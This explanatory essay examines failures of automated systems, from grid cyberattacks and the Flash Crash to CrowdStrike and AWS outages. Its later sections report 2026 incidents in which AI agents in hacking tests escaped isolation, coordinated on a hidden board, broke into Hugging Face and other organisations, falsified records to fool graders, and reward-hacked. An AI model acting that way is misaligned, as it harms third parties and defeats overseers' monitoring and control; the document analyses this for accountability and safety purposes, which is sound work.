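Attackers can use AI too. E-ISAC and SANS thought the greatest strength of the attackers in Ukraine in 2015 was the long preparation needed to learn how the companies' systems worked and to coordinate attacks on several sites. In Poland, the attackers spent a week exploring the smaller heat plant's network. They failed to connect to some of its devices, most likely because they had not explored thoroughly enough. They had already automated some of the damage. If AI did the exploration too, a small group of skilled people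 could prepare attacks on many more sites at once.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. An assessor should look for its latest results, because new models can quickly make old ones misleading, and should also check how it ran the tests. A test may overstate the risk if the simulated network has no staff to notice an intruder and disconnect a machine, or if testers switch off safeguards that ordinary users would face. It may understate what a well-funded group could do if it gives the model little time. A rising score is good evidence that attacks are becoming easier to carry out, but it can't be used to work out how likely an attack on a particular water company is next year. It is also little evidence of whether agents will break into systems without an attacker telling them to.

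### Who could answer for an attack

The full-accountability test gives different results for the attackers and for the companies that failed to keep them out. Most of the attackers are out of reach, like the intruder in the imagined grid case. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* attributes the 2015 attack to Russian state actors, but the US government did not publish that conclusion until July 2021, more than five years later. CISA's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017), updated the same day, also attributes the malware linked to the Kyiv outage to Russian state actors. The Record reports that the Polish attacks disclosed in January were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, though CERT Polska has not said who attacked the smaller heat plant.

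Operators and suppliers can be held accountable, and those in Poland had many security failures to explain. Every wind and solar farm that CERT Polska examined had an internet connection that required a password but no second proof of identity. Many devices still had their factory passwords. CERT Polska also had information that companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login might open many of them. Some of the damaged controllers could have checked new software for tampering, but this feature was off by default and nobody had turned it on. Turning it on might not have been enough, because a flaw in the feature let an attacker bypass it.

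A director who expected to lose her job over a default password would have had it changed. Firmer accountability would therefore have closed some of the easiest ways in and might have stopped several of these attacks, though it is hard to say how many. In Ukraine, only one of the six organisations the American team visited was following ICS-CERT's advice on monitoring, and it did not lose power. But two of the five that weren't following it didn't lose power either, so this is weak evidence that better monitoring would have prevented the outages.

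Even a careful owner would have struggled to anticipate the attack on the smaller heat plant. The intruders got in through a wind farm and crossed a private mobile network managed by another company. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack by such a route. The plant could have changed the factory password on its own device, but it could not control which other devices could reach that device through the network. Each company controlled one part of the defence, so making one person at the plant responsible would have left the other parts unattended.

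Stricter punishment could also make attacks harder to discover. CERT Polska learned of this attack because the plant reported an unexplained shutdown, even though it believed a contractor had caused it. A manager who faces dismissal for any successful attack has good reason to accept that explanation and tell nobody. A forum would do better to punish neglected defences and concealment, and to give managers credit for reporting attacks honestly.

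### A compromised clerk and a compromised controller

Offices run by people are not very secure. Clerks take bribes, guards let in visitors with a convincing story, and spies have worked in ministries for decades. Replacing a corrupt office with software might therefore improve security, even if someone could hack the software. Anyone who objects to the handover on security grounds needs to show that the software would be less secure than the office it replaces.

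The strongest reason to think machine control might add to this risk is that a single compromise can do more harm. In the invented agency, a clerk who spends 15 minutes on each case decides 32 cases a day, so bribing her corrupts at most 32 decisions a day, while a criminal who controls the program can corrupt all 20,000. To corrupt that many through bribery, he would have to bribe 625 clerks, any of whom might go to the police. If each clerk independently has a 5% chance of reporting the bribe, his chance of recruiting even 50 without being reported is about 8%.

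Clerks in a thoroughly corrupt office do not decide independently whether to take bribes, because they know their colleagues are taking them too. A corrupt minister can also affect every case with one instruction, but it has to pass through people who could refuse it or tell a journalist. An intruder who changes a number in a program meets no such resistance. This resistance is a real advantage of human institutions, but Robodebt showed that it can fail for years.

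Concentration can also help the defenders. An agency can watch one program more closely than 625 people, and attackers cannot coerce a program by threatening its family. If the agency has kept a clean copy, it can reload the program in hours, as the Polish plant did with its controllers, whereas replacing a corrupt workforce takes years. Machine control may therefore reduce petty corruption but increase the chance of a rare, very large attack. A licensing office where bribery is routine might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it is much worse for a power grid, where a single successful attack could kill people.

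Designers can also make a controller more like a clerk by limiting what it can reach. E-ISAC and SANS suggest letting one workstation operate only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones, so that an intruder who takes over one cannot black out the whole region. The benefits agency could stop any account from changing more than a few dozen payments an hour without approval from a second person on a separate system. These limits slow legitimate work too, so the agency should calculate the savings from a handover with the limits in place.

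## Judging the risk of failures that spread without an attacker

A grid company that splits control of its breakers between two workstations limits the damage from a mistake as well as from an intruder. Mistakes need their own assessment because automated systems can react to each other or share a part that fails, which can make the harm far larger than the original fault.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. One of his main cases was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not make sense of. Perrow blamed two properties. In a system with complex interactions, the parts affect each other in unplanned ways that operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step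 follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is no slack to stop a fault from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops teaching in another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators can see what is going wrong. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

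He doubted that better management could solve this. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs everyone to follow central instructions at once, and he thought no organisation could do both. He also warned that safety devices add parts and connections, which create new ways to fail.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful than Perrow. From the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company, which all had few accidents for such dangerous work. They found constant training, overlapping checks and staff who reported their own mistakes. In an emergency, authority moved from the senior officer to whoever knew most about the problem. Perrow had thought an organization could not combine central control with this kind of local authority.

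The disagreement is hard to settle, because a long safe record may mean either that an organisation is reliable or that a rare accident hasn't happened yet. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against near misses with American nuclear weapons. He found more support for Perrow, although there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Even if the Berkeley group is right, its remedy, like Bainbridge's, is expensive because it needs well-trained people with time to spare.

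### Programs that sold to each other

US share prices had already been falling for much of 6 May 2010 when the Flash Crash began. Preliminary figures from the US securities and futures regulators (SEC and CFTC, 2010) put the S&P 500 share index down 4.35% at 2:40 p.m. and down 8.58% between 2:45 and 2:47.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of how the crash began. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500), worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains how this created a loop, since selling raised the volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute,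 so the program sells 900 in the next. If other traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, with no new buyer arriving, the program sells 3,600.

High-speed trading firms passed contracts back and forth. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The E-mini's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes (passage reprinted in Mother Jones, 2010). By 2:45:28, unfilled buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. But the fall had already spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades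 at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini trades from that day and the three days before. The fastest traders did not change how they traded during the crash. The firms that bought and resold contracts within the day never held more than about 6,000 between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The market ran out of buyers even though these firms traded as they usually did, which is close to what Perrow describes. But the data cover only the futures market, and the most extreme prices occurred elsewhere.

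An attacker may have contributed to the crash. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing, which in his case meant placing large orders that he intended to cancel. US authorities said his orders had added to the imbalance that day. The size of their effect is disputed, and the loop between the selling program and the other traders did not depend on him.

### One missed server

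Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had broken customers' orders into smaller ones and used a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

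In July 2012 Knight installed new trading code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

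The failure began inside one company, Knight, but it also distorted the prices at which other investors bought and sold. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half the trades.

### One faulty file

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors companies' computers for signs of an attack, and it regularly updates the software's detection rules. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released a faulty update. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the fault crashed Windows computers that received it before 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to companies that run critical services, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

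CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. This did no harm while the rules allowed any value in the 21st place. When one of the new rules required a specific value there, the software tried to read an item that did not exist. Because the software ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. The tests had missed the mismatch because they also allowed any value in the 21st place.

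CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers choose when to install them. About 99% of its software was back online by 29 July. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The customers' systems could fail together without interacting because the customers had all bought the same security software, which reduced the risk of attack but added the risk of a shared failure.

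### Backups that erased an address

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 began when two copies of the same program interfered with each other. AWS rents computing to other organisations, and many of its own services depend on a database called DynamoDB. To reach the database, a computer looks up the database's name in the domain name system and receives a numerical address. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one program regularly drew up new lists of addresses, and another program installed them. AWS ran three copies of the second program in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed.

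Shortly before 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, a second copy installed a much newer list. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its old one. The second copy deleted out-of-date lists, including the one now in use. This left the database's name with no address, and none of the copies could install another list.

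Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but other systems had fallen behind. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to keep renewing its hold on each server, and it needed the database to do so. When the database returned, the system had so many renewals to make that they expired faster than it could complete them. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began selectively restarting the system's machines. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because its network settings had not yet arrived, and at 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off that automatic response. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

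This fits Perrow's warning about safety devices, since the fault could not have occurred with only one copy of the installing program. But a single copy might well have failed more often. The Berkeley group's ideas also get some support, since AWS's engineers tried to avoid causing further damage while they worked, whereas Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

| Event | How the failure spread | Duration | Estimated damage |
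|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Programs reacted to each other's trades | 36 minutes from the start of the sale | Over $1 trillion in share value, mostly recovered the same day |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One firm's program repeated orders and moved market prices | 45 minutes | Over $460 million for Knight |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Customers used the same product | 78 minutes of faulty updates, then days of repairs | $5.4 billion for large US companies |
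| AWS, 2025 | Two copies of a program collided, and other services depended on the result | 14½ hours | No reliable total |

Before a handover, an assessor can look for shared parts by listing what the new system and its fallback depend on, then checking who else depends on the same things. AWS's call-centre service failed in the same outage, so an agency that planned to take applications by phone if its website went down could have lost both. Reactions between systems are harder to find, because each program may pass every test when it runs alone.

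### A hundred offices or one system

Suppose a country has 100 benefits offices that work independently, and a failure closes each one on 1% of days. On average, one office is closed each day, so the country loses 1% of its service. The chance that all 100 close on the same day is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Ten or more would close on the same day only about once in 36,000 years.

The government replaces the offices with one shared system that fails on 0.1% of days. This cuts the average loss of service tenfold, to 0.1%. But each failure stops all service, and one will happen about every 1,000 days, or a little under three years.

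The shared system is better if the harm depends only on the number of lost office-days, but often it also depends on how many offices close at once. When one office closes, applicants can go to the next town, and staff from other offices can help clear the backlog. Suppose a single closure costs £10,000 in delays and extra work. The separate offices then cost an average of £10,000 a day. The shared system costs more than that if a total failure costs over £10 million, ten times the cost of 100 closures on different days. For routine letters, a total failure would probably cost less. For emergency payments, it might cost more, because families with no money for food would have nowhere else to go. The shared system also looks worse if its failures last longer than a day or if some of the harm is irreversible.

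The calculation overstates the benefit of separate offices, because they are rarely independent. If all 100 use the same security software and it crashes their computers one day in 2,000, they will all close together about once every five and a half years, even though each has its own manager and computers. Dividing a system among several suppliers therefore reduces the risk of total failure only if those suppliers don't rely on the same part.

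### Prices that rise without an agreement

The events so far involved a visible breakdown, but automated systems can also do harm while reacting to each other smoothly. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) simulated firms that each let a learning program set their prices. Each program tried different prices, recorded the profit and gradually settled on the most profitable ones, given what every firm had charged in the previous round. The programs could not send each other messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

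With two firms, the programs ended up earning about 85% of the extra profit that a cartel could make over normal competition, and with four firms, 56%. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, which made the first cut unprofitable. Human cartels deter cheating in much the same way. Over several rounds, both programs returned to their high prices.

These results came from a simple, stable market, and the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a day, that would take centuries. In later simulations, some other ways of learning led to much more competitive prices. Evidence from a real market is less direct, because Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had to infer from sudden changes in pricing which German petrol stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations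 competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted it.

Language models may not need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices in a similar simulated market, and prices rose above the competitive level within runs of 300 rounds. When the instructions reminded the models that undercutting a rival usually sells more, they charged less, but still above the competitive level. A manager could therefore raise prices unintentionally by leaving out such a reminder, without ever speaking to a competitor.

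Competition law has trouble with separate pricing programs that learn to keep prices high by reacting to each other, because it mainly prohibits agreements. In the United States and the European Union, a firm may generally watch its rivals' prices and respond to them, as long as it decides independently. Authorities have had more success where competitors use the same software. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose program recommended rents to competing landlords using private data from all of them. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' current private data to set rents. A California law in force since January 2026 also targets pricing algorithms that competitors share. These measures do much less about programs that competitors run separately.

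### AI agents that affect each other

Organisations are beginning to let AI agents deal with other organisations' agents, which could create both kinds of failure where people used to talk to each other. In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency's agent pays a woman three days late. Her bank's agent detects the missing income and lowers her overdraft limit, so her rent payment fails. Her landlord's agent reports the arrears to a tenancy database. The benefits agent treats the report as a sign that she may have moved and suspends her next payment. Each agent has followed its instructions, but the woman could lose her home because one payment was three days late.

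Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that risk can arise even when every component behaves as intended. They adapt a safety engineering method developed by Nancy Leveson, who also investigated the Therac-25 accidents. Analysts start from the losses people want to prevent, then map who or what controls each part of the system. They can then look for actions that would be dangerous in some circumstances, even if nothing has broken. Applied to the example, the method would show that the benefits agent treats a consequence of its own late payment as new evidence. Barrett and colleagues have worked out their version for a simple control system, and say they have not yet fully addressed systems with several AI agents.

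Other work classifies possible failures. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) builds scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system. In the grid, trading agents might all follow the same signal, or keep energy prices high without agreeing to. In the welfare system, agents might end up scoring people's social behaviour even though nobody asked them to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. These scenarios and categories help an assessor think of questions to ask, but they can't show how likely any of the failures is.

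*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models to measure how much they overlap. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. An agency that uses a second company's model to check the first may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects. The overlap may differ on benefit claims, so the agency would need to measure it on its own cases.

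### Who could answer for these failures

Knight was clearly responsible for its failure, and it paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges on top of its trading losses, according to an SEC press release (2013). The SEC wrote in its order that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. A manager who knew about the old code and feared dismissal would surely have asked for one, so most of this risk disappears under the full-accountability test.

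But making someone responsible was not enough. US rules already required Knight's chief executive to certify its controls every year, but the certificate he signed in March 2012 confirmed only that the company had "processes" for complying, and he did not notice the mistake. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after using test data in live trading, and had responded mainly by fixing that fault. It had a strong financial reason to prevent a larger loss, but its managers did not know where the danger was, so a bigger fine would have helped only if it had made them look for it.

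No one firm controlled the outcome of the Flash Crash. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the futures regulator's commissioners, concludes that "there was no one culprit". But the mutual fund company does have something to explain, because it had handled an earlier sale of the same size differently. It had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. A fund manager who expected to answer for the effect on the market would probably have used that method again, and this particular crash might not have happened.

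Stricter accountability for the firms on the other side might have made things worse. A head of trading who must answer for her firm's losses has good reason to stop buying when prices fall unusually fast. If every firm does that, there are no buyers left. To keep them in the market, a forum would have to hold each firm responsible for the effects of all of them leaving, which no firm can predict or prevent alone.

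Accountability for a shared supplier is also incomplete. CrowdStrike can answer for its tests, and Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at about $500 million, has sued it. Each director who chose CrowdStrike, a leading supplier, made a defensible decision, but no one at its customers was responsible for how many other critical services used the same product. Similarly, the director of the benefits agency can answer for whether her staff could make emergency payments without their cloud provider. But she can't tell whether the banks and food charities that claimants would turn to depend on the same provider, unless a regulator collects that information from all of them.

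## When an AI system acts outside its instructions

The director of the benefits agency may not know what the banks depend on, but she can ask her engineers what steps her program takes, because somebody wrote them. Robodebt's averaging and Knight's old trading code followed steps that programmers had written, even though the results were bad. An AI agent works out its own steps toward a goal its owner sets, so the owner can approve the goal without having imagined what the agent will do to reach it.

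In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described a small example it found while reviewing how it had trained some of its models. An agent had the harmless task of publishing a post on a practice social media site and making it show a particular time. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent took full control of the machine, which nobody had asked it to do, and changed the time from there. The training process rewarded it for finishing the task, which can make similar behaviour more likely later.

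Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on a task without doing what people wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a system can end up with the wrong aim. First, developers may reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Second, a system can draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place, an error that tests with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed.

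### Degrees of lost control

Losing control of a system for a few minutes is very different from losing it for good. In the mildest case, an agent breaks a rule during a test and the tester ends the run. A more serious case is an agent that reaches someone else's computers, because stopping the agent doesn't undo what it did there. Worse still is an agent that keeps running after its owner has tried to stop it. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for the most serious end of this scale and explicitly distinguish it from the unintended behaviour of today's systems.

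They name three conditions for the active form. The systems need the capability to undermine the people overseeing them, which includes hiding their actions, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown. They also need a propensity to use these abilities against people's wishes, either because somebody directs them to or because they have acquired the wrong aim. They then need the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and what the AI can reach and is permitted to do. A customer service chatbot has far less opportunity than an agent that can rent new computers. An organisation that buys an agent can do little to change its capability or propensity, but it controls most of the agent's opportunity.

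Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some think AI could eventually cause human extinction. Others find this implausible because they expect AI systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues don't take a side, and conclude there is too little evidence to tell how today's behaviour would carry over to more capable systems. They published this in February 2026, a few months before two companies reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

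### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. To measure their full ability, it left out safeguards that its customers' versions have. It ran the tests on computers that it had tried to isolate from the internet, but agents got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model, not intended for release, did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

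The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one, and obtained passwords, limited internal data and four private collections of code. They also broke into another organisation's application on a cloud service, and later took over part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
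|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unapproved message board and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents overloaded a shared service, and staff found that they had gained administrator access to it | Repaired the service and restarted hacking tests |
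| 8 July | Agents reached the internet by a new route | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which then cut off their access | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network led staff to the agents | Stopped the test, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day |
| 23–29 July | Staff found one more version of the model still running | Shut down the whole family of models |

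OpenAI also let outsiders examine what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at the company for six days and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board over five days. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

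Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was marked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but their messages show that they expected the marking program to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

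### Three organisations that Anthropic's models reached

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment.

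At one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real machines. This gave it access to another organisation, a security company, where it obtained passwords and used them to go further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into the third organisation's application.

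The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its hacking tests that day, and found all three cases by the next day. It told the supplier on 27 July and contacted the affected organisations. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

The models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into these differences, because the models faced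 different tasks that weren't designed to compare them.

### How close this came to lasting loss of control

People did not permanently lose control in any of these cases. Hugging Face shut the agents out, OpenAI could stop its models once it knew what they were doing, and Anthropic's runs had already ended. Nobody can make a stolen file secret again, but the organisations could change their passwords and rebuild their systems.

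The cases are also weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. All of the break-ins happened in tests that lacked the usual safeguards and asked the models to hack something. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic found only six runs with such attacks out of 141,006, but that figure depends on how its tests were built and can't be applied to a benefits office.

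The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests, in a task that looks much more like office work. In May an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that needed files from the internet, which it was not allowed to use. It tried to break into a shared service to get them, but failed. An agent at the benefits agency might do something similar if it had to confirm a claimant's address and a landlord's database denied it access.

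In February Bengio and colleagues described agents that failed on long tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. That description now seems dated, because in the July attack groups of agents worked around repairs and shared what they learned for days. The agents also tried to hide things, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of those whose records they examined had falsified some of what the records showed. The falsifications they found were small trials, and the reasoning they saw was about fooling the marking program, not people. OpenAI reports that the tampering it observed never affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered records that Wijk and colleagues were given. Investigators who rely on an agent's log would need to know which account is right.

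Even so, the agents were some way from meeting all three conditions for lasting loss of control. They had some of the capabilities and, in these tests, the propensity. Their opportunity came from test environments that people had failed to seal. These events don't show whether the agents could have kept running against a determined effort to shut them down.

### The companies were known, but control had already failed

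These incidents test the difference between accountability and control better than hypothetical cases, because we know which companies were responsible and both published detailed explanations. But those explanations came after the event. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion a week before OpenAI realised its own agents were involved. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police without a suspect.

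Anthropic's cases show that accountability can fail before anyone complains to a court or regulator. Two of the organisations did not know that anyone had broken in, so they could not have complained. They found out from Anthropic, which had looked because OpenAI had gone public. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst of them, ideally with independent researchers.

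The investigation at OpenAI shows the strengths and limits of a voluntary inquiry. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and saw more than a thousand records with the agents' reasoning intact. But OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions, which excluded whether its safeguards had worked. It also had the right to remove any non-public information, though the investigators believe they disclosed any important removals. In Bovens's terms, the investigators could ask questions and pass judgement but not impose consequences. There was too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

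Much of the risk disappears when we apply the full-accountability test to OpenAI. If one named manager had known everything that OpenAI's staff knew, and had expected to lose her job if agents attacked another company, she would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, or at least not restarted it on 7 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. A worried manager would have asked why the monitors were not running on these tests.

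Part of the risk would have remained, because the manager might have repaired the weaknesses she knew about, as OpenAI did. OpenAI's repairs held for about two days before agents found another way out through a previously unknown flaw. She could have avoided such an escape only by stopping the tests. But companies run these tests to find out what a model can do before they release it, and a manager who cancels them to protect her job may leave customers to discover the danger. Punishing her for the break-in also would not have helped Hugging Face while it was happening.

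### Does "rogue" shift the blame?

Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "rogue models" had hacked another company. "Rogue" can suggest that the models turned against a blameless owner, as when a bank might talk about a rogue trader. The opposing view is that these were ordinary failures of engineering and supervision, and that calling the software rogue excuses the people responsible too easily.

Many of the facts support this view. OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent, sometimes rewarded it for cheating during training, gave it tasks that may have been impossible, and did not extend its monitoring to the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several warnings. Anthropic gave its models false information about where they were and then failed to check the connection. It calls the result closer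 to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and saw no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. But companies may have a reason to prefer this explanation, because a badly built test will worry customers less than a model that misbehaves.

Other facts are hard to explain by bad engineering alone. Nobody chose Hugging Face as a target, and some of OpenAI's agents described the attack in their reasoning as outside their task. One agent held back because it was not supposed to harm real systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Over 90% of the agents already established on the board quickly joined in, but some refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Anthropic's models also responded differently after the same kind of human mistake, although replacing one model with another should have made no difference if only the engineering mattered.

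The two views are compatible. A zoo that leaves a cage open is to blame even though nobody told the tiger where to go. But the open cage is dangerous because of the tiger, so the zoo needs to know how tigers behave as well as how to fix a lock. People can call an agent's behaviour dangerous without deciding whether it has intentions, and Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities purely by what a system does. "Rogue" is a bad word for this because it suggests that the system has a will of its own and draws attention away from the managers. "Engineering failure" can also mislead if it makes people think that better containment would have been enough.

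### Loss of control as a broken feedback loop

Safety engineers can analyse such failures without first deciding whether to blame the person or the machine. They use STPA, a method that Barrett and colleagues adapted from Nancy Leveson and that is based on her accident model, STAMP. In this approach, people first set safety constraints, which are limits that the system must stay within. A controller decides what should happen, an actuator carries out the decision, and a sensor reports back on the process under control. People lose control whenever the system goes outside its limits.

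This definition is much broader than that of Bengio and colleagues. The July attack was not a loss of control by their definition, because people could regain control at a reasonable cost, but under STAMP it was one from the moment the agents got out. The narrower definition suits a debate about catastrophe, but an agency deciding whether to use an agent will learn more from the broader one, because it also covers failures that are still small enough to correct.

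Barrett and colleagues apply their version to a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, and look for failures in each part of the loop. Suppose the agents may read only the chats of people named in a warrant, and human supervisors are the controller. The loop could then fail in the following ways, each of which has a counterpart at OpenAI.

| Part of the loop | Imagined failure at the intelligence agency | Failure at OpenAI |
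|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Logs count the chats that agents read, but don't show whose they are | Monitors of the agents' reasoning were not running |
| Controller | Supervisors assume that agents read only suspects' chats | On-call staff thought the test could continue, and leaders did not know what the board meant |
| Actuator | An order to stop misses some copies of the agent | Staff had to shut down a further version days after the others |
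| Controlled process | An update makes agents follow suspects' friends as well | Agents found a new way out after the repairs |

The comparison helps explain why a human in the loop was not enough. OpenAI had people who could stop the test, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not have the same information as the team that saw the message board in May. Giving them more authority would not have helped, because they lacked information rather than power. Wiener made the same point about the operator who doesn't know that the machine needs stopping.

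Barrett and colleagues do not try to explain why an AI system acquires the wrong aim, or to decide whether anyone should build or use the system. Their method also requires an analyst to think of a limit before checking whether the system could cross it. Before May, an analyst might well have left out the limit that agents in separate tests must not organise themselves, because OpenAI thought it had kept the agents apart.

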